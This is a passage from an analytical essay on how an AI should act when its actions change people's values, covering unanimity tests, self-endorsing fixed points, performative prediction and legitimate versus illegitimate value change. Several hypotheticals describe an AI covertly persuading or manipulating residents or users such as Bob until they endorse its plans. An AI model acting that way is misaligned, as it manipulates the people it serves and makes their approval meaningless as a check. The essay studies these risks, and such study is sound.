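Any single set of values can block an action, but the AI can do nothing without support from any of them. Bob as a believer would score the conspiracy theories far above being left alone, but Bob in his natural state would not, which is enough to stop the AI. In the town, both approaches give the same answer.

By baseline values, leaving the town alone (N) scores 6, the arts city 5 and the virtual worlds 3. N is also the only option left after the unanimity test. The arts city is better than N for the starting residents but worse in the other three rows of the town's table, and the virtual worlds are better than N only for the people who would live in them.

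This result arises partly because the AI has so few options. Suppose it could also repair the town's flood defenses, and that everyone in the table would rate this above being left alone, as would the people who had lived behind the new defenses. The AI could then do something useful without taking sides.

But Θ includes every state of mind that the AI could produce. If the AI could turn the residents into people who, even after ideal reflection, would rather live with the floods, those people could veto the repairs, even if the AI never intended to create them. A more persuasive AI could produce more kinds of people, so the test would allow it to do less. This seems perverse, since the AI's ability to talk people out of wanting flood defenses doesn't affect whether they should have them.

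A narrower test would count only the people who exist before the action, those who would exist if the AI did nothing, and those the action would produce. The flood defenses would then pass. The arts city would still fail, because it scores below N by both baseline values and its own residents' values. The virtual worlds would also fail, because the starting residents rate them at 2 and being left alone at 5.

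### Advertising, judged by tastes before and after

Economists have a similar problem with advertising, which can change the tastes they would use to judge it. In *Advertising and Welfare* (working paper 1976, published 1978), Dixit and Norman judged advertising by people's tastes both before and after it changed them. They concluded that in a wide range of plausible circumstances there is too much advertising, even by the tastes it has created.

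Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, explains how the argument works for a monopolist whose advertising raises both its price and its sales. Let ΔΠ be the change in its profit after paying for the advertising, Q₀ the quantity it sold beforehand, and ΔP the rise in price. For a small increase in advertising, the change in total welfare, which counts both the buyers and the firm, is

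ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − Q₀ΔP

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units, and a small campaign raises the price by 10 cents and the firm's profit by $60. Buyers now pay $100 more for the units they were already buying. That $100 is a transfer from buyers to the firm rather than a gain to society, and subtracting it from the $60 leaves a loss of about $40.

The formula is the same whether one uses the old tastes or the new ones. The extra units that people buy because of the campaign have a different value under each, but for a small campaign this difference is negligible. At the level of advertising that maximizes profit, a small cut costs the firm almost nothing, so it would increase welfare under either set of tastes.

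This argument depends on judging the situations before and after the campaign by the same tastes, so buyers who come to love a product don't count as better off just because they love it more. In terms of the town's table, Dixit and Norman compare scores only within a row, as the unanimity test does.

According to Bagwell, Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare* that people may value the prestige that advertising gives a product. If so, they gain on every unit they were already buying, and the formula leaves out this gain.

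Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, is willing to accept the later tastes as the standard but shows that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. The argument assumes that, by those later tastes, the right people were already buying the product before the campaign. If the campaign makes the product very valuable to someone who wasn't buying it, she may gain a lot. Bagwell shows that once such gains count, a monopolist may advertise too little, even if its advertising raises the price.

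These replies show that even a fixed set of tastes can give the wrong verdict if the calculation treats a whole population as one person. The unanimity test could go wrong in the same way, because each score in the town's table combines the views of 1,000 residents. A policy might score higher than N in every row while ruining the lives of a few people in each.

Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* describes a simpler case with two goods in fixed supply. The sellers use up some of their own goods on advertising. This makes buyers want what the sellers offer, and improves the sellers' terms of trade so much that they end up consuming more of both goods. The buyers must then consume less of both, so they are worse off by any ordinary tastes.

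But Steedman warns that the two rankings may disagree in other cases. Suppose advertising gives people true information, and the outcome is slightly better by their informed preferences but much worse by their earlier, mistaken ones. He sees no obvious way to combine these into an overall judgment. Extrapolation should remove this conflict, but not one between people who know the same facts and care about different things. Dixit and Norman's method gives no answer in the second case, whereas under the unanimity test the AI should not act.

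### Keeping options open

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) treats disagreements between people similarly. According to Arbital, if nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes oppose an AI turning humanity into paperclips but differ on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and leave the toppings alone. The same approach could apply to the different sets of values that one group might come to hold depending on what the AI does.

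CEV is less strict than the unanimity test, however, because a weak objection from a few people need not block an action that matters greatly to everyone else. According to Arbital, if extrapolated wishes conflict everywhere, the designers have probably chosen a poor way of extrapolating and should reconsider it. Arbital's list of unhelpful responses to someone with inconsistent preferences also includes refusing to deal with her. The same criticism would apply to an AI that never finds an action it may take.

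Keeping options open can also require action. If a river is about to wash away the only bridge out of the town, doing nothing will reduce the residents' choices. An AI that aims to let them decide later should repair the bridge and prefer policies they could reverse. Under the unanimity test, reversibility counts only if people's values happen to favor it.

Whether this much caution is a fault depends on what the AI is for. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, people should ask whether to build the system at all. This is reasonable for a news feed, where holding back mostly means losing engagement. In the town, caution leaves the starting residents with a policy they rate at 5 instead of the arts city, which they would have rated at 8. They might reasonably accept this loss in exchange for protection from an AI that could change their values, especially as they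 would come to dislike the arts city.

That protection depends on how good the outcome would be if the AI did nothing. Suppose a flood would destroy the town if the AI left it alone, and every set of values in the table scored that outcome at 0, while the other scores stayed the same. The arts city and the virtual worlds would then both pass the unanimity test, and both would be Pareto efficient because neither beats the other in every row.

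According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg pointed out a similar danger in bargaining between people. If a randomly chosen person would rule the world whenever people failed to agree, a small minority who truly wanted to torment everyone else could demand almost anything in return for not doing so. The others would prefer nearly any deal to the risk of being ruled by one of them. In the flooded town, the AI could break the tie in favor of the virtual worlds, and the starting residents, who rate them at 2 and the arts city at 8, would no longer be able to veto that choice.

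## Choosing what the resulting people would endorse

In the flooded town, the virtual worlds' one advantage over the arts city is that their residents would choose them again. The arts city's residents give it a 3 and the virtual worlds a 4, so they would wish the AI had broken the tie the other way. This suggests the rule that an AI may take an action only if the action ranks best under the idealized values it produces. The people who live with the result would then have no reason, even after ideal reflection, to wish the AI had chosen differently.

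Let G(a) be the idealized values that people have after action a, and let F(v) be the action that values v rank best. An action is self-endorsing if

a = F(G(a))

The AI works out the values an action would produce in people, then works out which action those values favor. If that is the action it started with, the action is a fixed point, meaning an input that the procedure returns unchanged.

Without the flood, two of the town's policies pass. Residents whom the AI leaves alone (N) and residents of the virtual worlds (Q) each rank the policy they live under first. The arts city (P) fails because its residents prefer N by 6 to 3.

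The rule compares scores only within a row of the table, so it needs no common scale, and it doesn't bind later people to what earlier people wanted. It also avoids a problem that Carroll and colleagues found: scoring each moment by the values of that moment can reject a policy that is best by every set of values. Under this rule, if every set of values ranks one policy strictly first, F returns that policy whatever G produces, so it is the only self-endorsing choice. The woman in Bykvist's grid would prefer life A whichever life she led, so only A is self-endorsing for her.

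An AI could look for a self-endorsing policy by repeatedly working out which policy the people produced by the last one would favor, until the answer stops changing. The starting residents favor P, the people P produces favor N, and the people N produces also favor N, so the AI would settle on N. But an AI that began with the values of immersed residents would get Q at every step, so Q is as stable as N.

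The AI can predict all this without building anything. If it carried out each step in the town, it could get a different result, because demolishing an arts city doesn't bring back people who never lived in one. The function G depends only on the latest action, but real people also remember the earlier ones.

### When no choice endorses itself

There may be no choice that the resulting person would endorse. The simplest example is Yudkowsky's case of "muddle", in which a man would want a banana only if he didn't get one. Giving him the banana produces values that favor withholding it, and vice versa, so an AI that kept revising its choice to match his new values would switch back and forth forever. Derek's assistant faces much the same difficulty, because Derek wants to be a poet only until he becomes one.

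There could often be no option that the people it produces would favor. Suppose an AI has n options, and the people produced by each one are equally likely to favor any of the n, independently of the people produced by the others. The chance that no option is favored by the people it produces is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 30 percent for three options and approaches 37 percent as n grows. On average, exactly one option is favored by the people it produces, but many cases have none and many have several. Real people often grow fond of what they have, so they should favor the option that produced them more often than in this model.

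If no option passes, the AI could accept an action that the resulting people would rate at most, say, one point below the best alternative. Either choice about the banana would then pass if the man's complaints were mild enough. The margin has to be small, because the arts city would also pass with a margin of three points.

### Ratifiable decisions

Decision theorists have studied a similar loop, in which a choice changes the chooser's beliefs instead of her values. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Richard Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act looks at least as good as every alternative when one supposes that one has finally decided on it. He advised, roughly, choosing for the person one expects to be after choosing.

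In a well-known example, no decision is ratifiable. A man must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and he knows that Death, who predicts people very well, will wait for him in the city he chooses. Once he decides on either city, he has strong evidence that Death is there, so the other city looks better.

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) examines theories on which what someone ought to do, given her beliefs, can depend on what she believes she will do. The man's decision and the decision about the banana are self-frustrating, while the town's N and Q are self-reinforcing.

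Self-endorsement has the same structure as ratifiability, but it needs its own justification. The traveler wants to avoid Death throughout, so there is a fact about which city would serve his aim, and his later beliefs may be better evidence of it. Ratifiability is attractive partly because it takes that evidence into account. Residents who have come to love virtual worlds have different aims from the starting residents, and have not discovered that the starting residents' aims favored those worlds.

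One could also object that it makes no sense for an action to be right if performed and wrong if not. This objection relies on normative invariance, the principle that an action's moral status does not depend on whether anyone performs it. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that such dependence is not paradoxical in itself. *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008) discusses five counterexamples to the principle and concludes that it is false as it stands, and that any version modified to avoid them is no longer interesting.

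The objection applies only to a rule that judges every policy by the values people actually end up with. By that rule, the virtual worlds are right if the AI creates them and wrong if it leaves the town alone. Self-endorsement doesn't shift in this way, because the values Q would produce rank Q first whether or not the AI carries out Q. In practice, though, self-endorsement doesn't tell the AI which option to choose in either example, since neither choice about the banana passes and two of the town's policies do.

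### Choosing an amount

The banana is all or nothing. When the AI can choose an amount, it may be able to find a self-endorsing one in between. Suppose it provides x hours of free concerts a week, and people who receive x hours come to want c + kx hours, even after ideal reflection. Here c is what they want if they receive none, and k is how much each extra hour adds to what they want. A self-endorsing amount satisfies

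x = c + kx

so x = c/(1 − k), unless k is exactly 1. The table shows what happens if the AI keeps giving people the amount that its last choice led them to want.

| c | k | Self-endorsing amount | Result of repeated adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | From 0, it goes to 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and on toward 4 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 2 | From 2.2, it goes to 2.3, 2.45 and further away |
| 2 | 1 | None | It rises by 2 each time, without end |
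| 0 | 1 | Every amount | It stays wherever it starts |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | From 0, it goes to 4, 0, 4, 0 |

In the first row, each adjustment halves the distance to 4, so the AI reaches 4 from any starting amount. In the second, people's wants grow faster than the supply. Two hours would satisfy them exactly, but an AI that started a few minutes off would move further away with each adjustment. In the last row, as in the banana case, people want less the more they get, but unlike the man with the banana, they would be content with an amount in the middle.

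Now suppose the AI can provide at most 10 hours. With c = 2 and k = 1, no amount was self-endorsing without this cap, but now 10 hours is. People who receive 10 hours want 12, and 10 is the closest amount available. They endorse the AI's choice only because the AI can't give them more. People can therefore endorse a choice, in the sense of ranking it first among the options, without being satisfied with it.

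The limits also change the unstable case, c = −1 and k = 1.5. Two hours is still self-endorsing, and now 0 and 10 are too. People who receive nothing would like less than nothing, perhaps because they dislike noise from other people's concerts, and people who receive 10 hours want 14. An AI that starts slightly below 2 and keeps adjusting ends at 0, in a town that dislikes concerts, while one that starts slightly above 2 ends at 10, in a town that wants more concerts than it can have.

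### What the fixed-point theorems assume

Three standard theorems give conditions under which a fixed point must exist. Brouwer's theorem applies to a continuous function that takes each point in a set to a point in the same set. The set must be a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex part of a finite-dimensional space. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The amounts from 0 to 10 form such a set, which is why the cap guarantees a self-endorsing amount.

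Kakutani's theorem allows the rule to return several answers, as F does when actions tie for best. The answers for each point must form a nonempty convex set, and the rule's graph must be closed, which means that if a sequence of points and a corresponding sequence of answers both converge, the limit of the answers is an answer for the limit point. Like Brouwer's theorem, it guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't show how to reach one.

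Banach's theorem has a stronger conclusion but applies only to contractions, functions that reduce the distance between any two points by at least some fixed proportion. On a complete space (one without missing limit points), a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. The first row of the concert table is an example. When k is 1 or more, the function isn't a contraction.

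Human values may well satisfy some of these assumptions. Resources are finite, so it is reasonable to treat the AI's options as bounded. Continuity is more doubtful, because a small change in what happens to people can greatly change what they want. For example, a single sculpture converted Brenda, the atheist who visited the Vatican. Even if people's values change smoothly, their favorite policy can switch abruptly from one city plan to a completely different one when the second plan's score overtakes the first's.

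Convexity is a problem too, because half an arts city may be worth much less than half of a whole one, or may be impossible. Game theorists often deal with this by allowing lotteries. An AI could choose N with 40 percent probability and Q with 60 percent, and such mixtures form a convex set. But this helps only if people's values vary smoothly with the probabilities, and someone who has lived in a virtual world for ten years has been changed by that world rather than by the lottery that put him there.

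Contraction is the hardest assumption to defend. It requires some way to measure distances between sets of values, or at least between the actions they favor. It also requires the AI's influence to be weak enough that different actions lead people toward similar conclusions. That might be true of a system that recommends recipes, but it is unlikely to be true of an AI that can rebuild a city. So the more an AI could change people, the less reason we have to expect that a unique self-endorsing choice exists.

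These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The town has two self-endorsing policies even though its three separate options don't meet the conditions of any of the theorems. But a designer can't rely on the theorems to guarantee a self-endorsing policy in another town that fails the conditions.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The most developed mathematics of such loops comes from machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

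Let θ be a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people generate when an institution uses that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces:

θ_PS = the θ′ that minimizes the expected ℓ(z; θ′) for z drawn from D(θ_PS)

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is tested on its own data:

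θ_PO = the θ that minimizes the expected ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ)

Stability corresponds to self-endorsement, since it compares all the policies by the standard that one of them produces. Optimality corresponds to letting later values decide, since the people each policy creates score that policy.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. Each coin has a label x, which is 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, but the prediction changes the true probability to ½ + μx + εθx. The best parameter for predicting the coins that a model θ produces is therefore μ + εθ. This is the concert equation, with μ in place of c and ε in place of k. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one under squared error is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

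If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. For coins with the label 1, it predicts heads with probability 75 percent, which is correct. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts 83 percent when the true figure is about 77 percent, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict. An AI that makes people easier to please gains in the same way. Requiring stability removes the gain in the coin example, which is one of the better arguments for self-endorsement.

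When does a stable model exist, and when can retraining find it? Retraining means repeatedly fitting the best model to the data that the last one produced. The answer from Perdomo and colleagues depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and the strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss must curve. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

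ε < γ/β

this is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it. In the concert example with squared error, β and γ are equal, and the condition is that k lies between −1 and 1.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle, so weak influence isn't enough on its own. In one example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times θ. Because the loss is linear in θ for a given outcome, the best model is always at one end of the range. The only stable model is θ = 0, but retraining from anywhere else jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Something similar could happen with people who are nearly indifferent between two extreme policies, because the slightest influence would be enough to reverse their choice.

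Another example resembles a banana that the AI can cut, because the model can choose any number between 0 and 1. If the number is ½ or more, the outcome is 0, and if it is less than ½, the outcome is 1. No stable point exists, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Being able to choose an amount doesn't help, because the response jumps at ½. Real responses can jump too. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the chance that a public school student in Wisconsin graduates changes abruptly at the predicted score below which schools step in to help.

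Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close when a model's influence on the data, ε, is weak. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the distance between the two models is at most 2Lε/γ. A weakly influential AI would therefore do much the same under either rule, but for a very influential one the bound is too loose to rule out a large difference.

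### Harder cases and random choices

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when εβ/γ is even slightly more than 1, the limit that guarantees convergence, finding an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own choice.) Researchers expect that no efficient method exists for that task. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and people respond linearly, as they do to the concerts. Solving for a single quantity is easy, but the problem becomes hard when there are many quantities, each with its own limits and each affecting what people want of the others. An AI might therefore fail to find a self-endorsing plan even though one exists.

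Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the institution choose among several models at random. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would do better, on average, on the data that the mixture produces. They find one using low-regret learning methods, which over time do about as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. An even mixture of all the models such a method tries is approximately stable, however people respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments, again without requiring people's responses to vary continuously with the model. This would help considerably if each deployment changed the people it was tried on.

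A stable mixture can still disappoint everyone. Suppose people who get half a banana or less want a whole one, while people who get more than half want none. If an AI gives half of them exactly half a banana and the rest slightly more, the mixture is very nearly stable. Each person is still about half a banana away from what he wants, even though no fixed amount would have a lower average squared error for the wants these people now have.

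If nobody can cut the banana, even this solution is unavailable. Whatever the man gets is wrong, but one of the two fixed choices, always giving him a banana or never giving him one, would have been right at least half the time, given the wishes he actually had. So no method can have low regret. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees cover convex losses, and the loss from choosing between a whole banana and nothing isn't convex.

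Performative prediction also doesn't account for changes in people's standards, which is what happens in the town. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever an institution uses it, as if people had no memory. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of models. But both papers assume a fixed loss function, so the standard for a good prediction never changes.

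### Preferences that favor what people have

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied changing standards and called preferences adaptive if they shift toward whatever people currently have. More exactly, if people living with y prefer x, they must still prefer x to y once they live with x. He considered sequences of small improvements, in which people at each stage prefer the next stage to their own. Under the assumptions of his model, adaptive preferences prevent such a sequence from returning to where it started. The man with the banana doesn't have adaptive preferences, because getting what he wanted makes him want to give it up.

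With a few separate options, however, adaptive preferences can still go in a circle. Suppose people living with A rank B first, then A, then C. People living with B rank C first, then B, then A, and people living with C rank A first, then C, then B. None of the three options is self-endorsing, because the people living with each one rank another first. People who move from A to B, then to C, then back to A are glad of each move, yet they end up where they started.

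Even if a sequence ends, the people who began it may dislike where it leads. The town's starting residents prefer the arts city to being left alone, by 8 to 5. The arts city's residents prefer the virtual worlds to the arts city, by 4 to 3. People in the virtual worlds want to stay. So an AI could move the town into virtual worlds in two steps, each approved by the people living there at the time, even though the starting residents rank that outcome last. The AI would only have to avoid offering the arts city's residents their old town, which they would prefer to the virtual worlds.

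People can also choose their own future preferences. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim and colleagues, 2021) models someone who picks the worldview by which she will judge her later experiences. *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two pure worldviews and three actions. One action is a compromise, worth 0 under both worldviews. Each of the other two suits a different worldview, and is worth 1 under that worldview and −3 under the other.

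Someone who gives the two worldviews equal weight values either of the extreme actions at −1, so she chooses the compromise. If she converted fully to one worldview, she would take the action that suits it and value it at 1. In deciding whether to convert, she gives weight λ to her present view of that action and 1 − λ to her future view. Converting is therefore worth

(1 − λ)(1) + λ(−1) = 1 − 2λ

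for each later period, compared with 0 for the compromise. If λ is less than one half, she converts in the next period. If it is more, she keeps the compromise forever. Bernheim and colleagues had conjectured that people with inflexible minds (a high λ) would end up with a pure worldview, and Liu's example shows that this is not always true.

Either pure worldview sustains itself once she has adopted it. When λ is high, a mixture can also sustain itself, and where she ends up depends on where she started. When λ is low, she will convert to one of the pure worldviews, but the two are equally attractive and the model does not determine which she picks. Liu also shows that if each action has a single worldview that values it most, any equilibrium eventually leads to a pure worldview, although the compromise may last a very long time when the differences are small. He adds that the satisfaction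 people settle into does not provide a way to rank policies by welfare when those policies induce different preferences.

### Whoever picks the fixed point picks the values

The woman in Liu's example may be free to choose either worldview, since it is her own mind, but an AI choosing for other people is in a different position. If several actions are self-endorsing, an AI that picks one also picks the values by which people will approve of it, so the approval that was supposed to justify its choice is a result of that choice. In the town, the AI can produce residents who want to be left alone or residents who want virtual worlds, and either group will agree that it chose correctly. Always showing Bob conspiracy theories and never showing him any are both self-endorsing.

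Game theory describes the imbalance well. Anagnostides and colleagues note that stable models correspond to Nash equilibria and optimal ones to Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how others will respond. An AI that must choose a self-endorsing action can still act as a leader by predicting how each action would change people and then deciding which of the stable outcomes they will have.

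The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more persuasive. Suppose it can add a program of gentle persuasion to any policy. The arts city fails the test on its own but passes when combined with enough persuasion, because its residents will then rank it first. If the AI can bring people to endorse anything, even after ideal reflection, it can make any project part of a self-endorsing plan. This test therefore allows a more persuasive AI to do more, which is surely more dangerous than the unanimity test's opposite fault of allowing it to do less.

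A defender could reply that every powerful agent faces this problem. Parents choose among ways of raising a child, several of which the grown child would endorse, and few people conclude that they should stop raising children. Leaving the town alone is also one of the self-endorsing options, so an AI that does nothing is still choosing some values over others. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the AI could avoid the choice, but the rule still doesn't settle whose values count, which was its appeal. It needs a second rule to choose among the options that pass.

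The AI could pick the option rated highest by the people who would live under it. This means comparing the 9 for the virtual worlds with the 6 for being left alone, which again requires a common scale and rewards the AI for making people easy to please.

The AI could instead follow the loop from the starting values and accept the first policy that repeats, which is N. The result then depends on people who may never exist, although this method looks more neutral. If the residents of the arts city would give the virtual worlds a 7 instead of a 4, the sequence becomes P, Q, Q, and the AI creates virtual worlds. This happens even though the starting residents and the people who would live under N or Q are unchanged.

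Preferring stable fixed points to unstable ones doesn't help either, because an addiction or a closed belief system can be very stable. In the town, N and Q are both stable, so this preference doesn't decide between them. The AI may still have good practical reasons to avoid an outcome that a small error would upset, like the two hours of concerts.

Yudkowsky imagined a related choice, between several self-consistent endpoints for the extrapolation procedure itself, each best by its own criterion. He didn't mind which one resulted, writing "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable if all the endpoints are nice, but someone has to judge whether they are, and the people at each endpoint would judge their own to be nice.

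The most sensible second rule is probably to choose among the self-endorsing options by the starting values. In the town, those values rank N above Q, by 5 to 2. The AI then avoids both the arts city, which its residents would regret, and the virtual worlds, which the starting residents would hate. Under this rule, self-endorsement gives later people a veto over plans that earlier people would otherwise impose on them. But the veto is weak, because the AI can remove it by persuading the later people in advance. If the starting residents want an arts city badly enough, the plan that serves them best is to build it and make sure everyone comes to like it.

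Later approval would be poor evidence that nothing of this kind had happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the outcomes it predicts and still make predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the true outcomes. An AI that promised residents they would be pleased with the arts city, and then made sure they were, would likewise have a perfect record. Residents might come to love the city through ten years of concerts, classes and open argument, or through ten years of covert persuasion. If they ended up with the same values either way, both plans would be self-endorsing and have the same functions F and G.

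## Judging how values change instead of where they end up

The people who live in the virtual worlds (Q) give them a 9, but the table doesn't show whether the AI taught those people to love virtual worlds, persuaded them or manipulated them. Most people would want to know this before deciding how much the 9 should count. Some researchers therefore argue that neither earlier nor later values automatically deserve authority. They would hold an AI to standards for how it influences people, and respect later values that came about in an acceptable way.

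### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue formally that scores are not enough. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. But a nudge energizes her, and when energized she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

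Bob's numbers in the conspiracy example are the same as Diana's, and his state of mind changes in the same way. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. As with the pupil who ends up grateful for reading lessons, no single objective based only on the model can match both judgments. Designers could choose a different objective for each case. But a social media feed can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and nobody could sort all of these influences in advance.

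One could object that if Bob's case is worse because the theories would deceive him, perhaps natural Bob should score his first exposure at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues answer that people's feedback will rarely capture everything that matters morally, and that two such cases could have the same scores even if it did. They don't claim to have proved that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. But the argument does show that the model lacks the information people use to tell the cases apart, because it includes an action that changes someone's mind but not whether that action was a lie or a suggestion to exercise.

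### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, calls the general difficulty the value change problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how a change comes about. Ammann takes the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Just as an election can be legitimate whoever wins, a change in values can be legitimate whatever the person ends up valuing.

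She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, though both end up with the same taste. Finley's is somewhere in between.

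Ammann proposes two criteria to explain these reactions: how far the person directed the change herself, and how far she could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either, and the system may have exploited compulsive habits. By these criteria, the virtual worlds would be more acceptable if residents tried them gradually and could easily leave than if the AI moved everyone in at once, even though their score of 9 could be the same in both cases.

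The other half of the problem is value changes that never happen. An AI that suggests hobbies based on a man's existing tastes may keep him from discovering anything new, even though it forbids him nothing. Ammann also worries about values that people have turned into explicit measures, such as school grades. Grades draw attention to what they measure and away from things like curiosity, so people become less likely to notice what grades miss. If a company lets an AI screen job applicants by its written criteria, it loses chances for a human reader to realize that the criteria are wrong. This form of lock-in is less obvious than the robot blocking a player's way to the onions, but it could affect many more people.

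Ammann offers her criteria as a starting point, and they leave hard cases. Some changes that people welcome, such as becoming a parent, can't be stopped halfway. Her criteria would also rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, even if everyone would have approved. She accepts that a legitimacy standard will sometimes rule out good changes because she thinks abandoning it risks much worse outcomes.

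Directing a change oneself is harder to define. Daniel acted on a suspicion that jazz was worth the effort. If an AI had planted that suspicion, he would have gone to the same concerts just as freely. The criteria therefore must cover the whole history of a change, including how the person came to want it. That history may have no clear beginning for someone who has talked to AI systems since childhood.

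### Preferences about how preferences form

Another approach is to ask people which kinds of influence they accept. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, keep or act on. Someone may have racist instincts, for instance, and wish she didn't. (They point out that the usual conditions for idealizing preferences, such as calm reflection, are themselves meta-preferences.)

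Preference-change preferences are a separate category that covers how preferences form. A man might be glad to love jazz and still object to having learned to love it under hypnosis. Without this category, an AI could use methods people would hate to give them exactly the preferences they wish they had.

Franklin and colleagues collect several existing standards that could express such preferences. Under one, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Under another, influence is objectionable if people aren't aware of it, because they can't understand why they have the preferences they do. A third allows guidance toward a person's own goals but not attempts to change those goals. The draft EU AI Act of 2021 prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes physical or psychological harm.

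These standards can conflict. A hidden message that helped a smoker quit, as she had long wanted to, would serve her own goal and might harm nobody, so it could meet the last two standards, but it would fail the first two because she wouldn't know about it or have a chance to reflect on it. A philosophy class that set out to change students' ambitions would do so openly and engage their capacity to reflect, but it would break the rule against trying to change people's goals. Franklin and colleagues don't rank the standards, and they warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They mainly propose a research program on how preferences change, which would help designers predict an AI's influence but not decide which influence to allow.

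Tan Zhi-Xuan and coauthors consider what an AI assistant should do when a person's preferences change. If she has only learned new facts, the AI can serve her better-informed preferences. But if her informed preferences change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, the later ones are no more informed than the earlier ones. They suggest holding the AI to the ideal of a good assistant instead of satisfying one set of preferences or the other. A good assistant recognizes that some options may not be comparable, helps the person understand them, and leaves the decision to her. It also lets her values develop without manipulating or restricting them.

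For Aneri, who is choosing between police and conservation work, such an assistant would explain that police training tends to make people value conformity more, but it wouldn't decide how much her future self's approval should count. This is sensible for an assistant whose one client can decide for herself. It gives less guidance to an AI that runs a town's services, which may have to act before the residents agree on anything. The ideal also requires values to develop in acceptable ways, and Zhi-Xuan's group leaves it to society to work out which ways are acceptable.

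They also discuss a way to remove an AI's motive to steer people. Suppose an AI earns reward R(s, c) for reaching state s under instruction c, and adds up its rewards over time. It can earn more by persuading its user to give easier instructions. To avoid this, designers could build an AI that compares outcomes only when they occur under the same sequence of instructions. If designers applied the same idea to values, the AI would gain nothing by converting Bob. But it would also have no reason to avoid converting him by accident, so it would still need a rule against doing so.

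### Constructive Alignment's five constraints

*Constructive Alignment* turns standards like these into constraints on an AI's policy. It divides a person's preferences at time t, written θ_t, into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. It also tracks her beliefs and distinguishes the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app presents options. The AI tries to maximize its estimate of her well-being over the whole period, but may use only policies that meet the constraints.

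| Constraint | What it measures | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time | More conflict than a set tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | How much she would prefer a readily available alternative, judged by her preferences at the end | More dissatisfaction than a set tolerance |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences move from where a baseline policy would have taken them | Moving them too far in total or too fast at any step |
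| Epistemic integrity | Error in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences | Any expected increase in those errors from one step to the next |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much she can still shape her own future | Committing her to one course while the AI is unsure what she wants |

The first four constraints have formulas, while the fifth is a general requirement. For bounded influence, let π be the AI's policy, π₀ the baseline policy, and d a measure of distance between preferences. The influence at time t is

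Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

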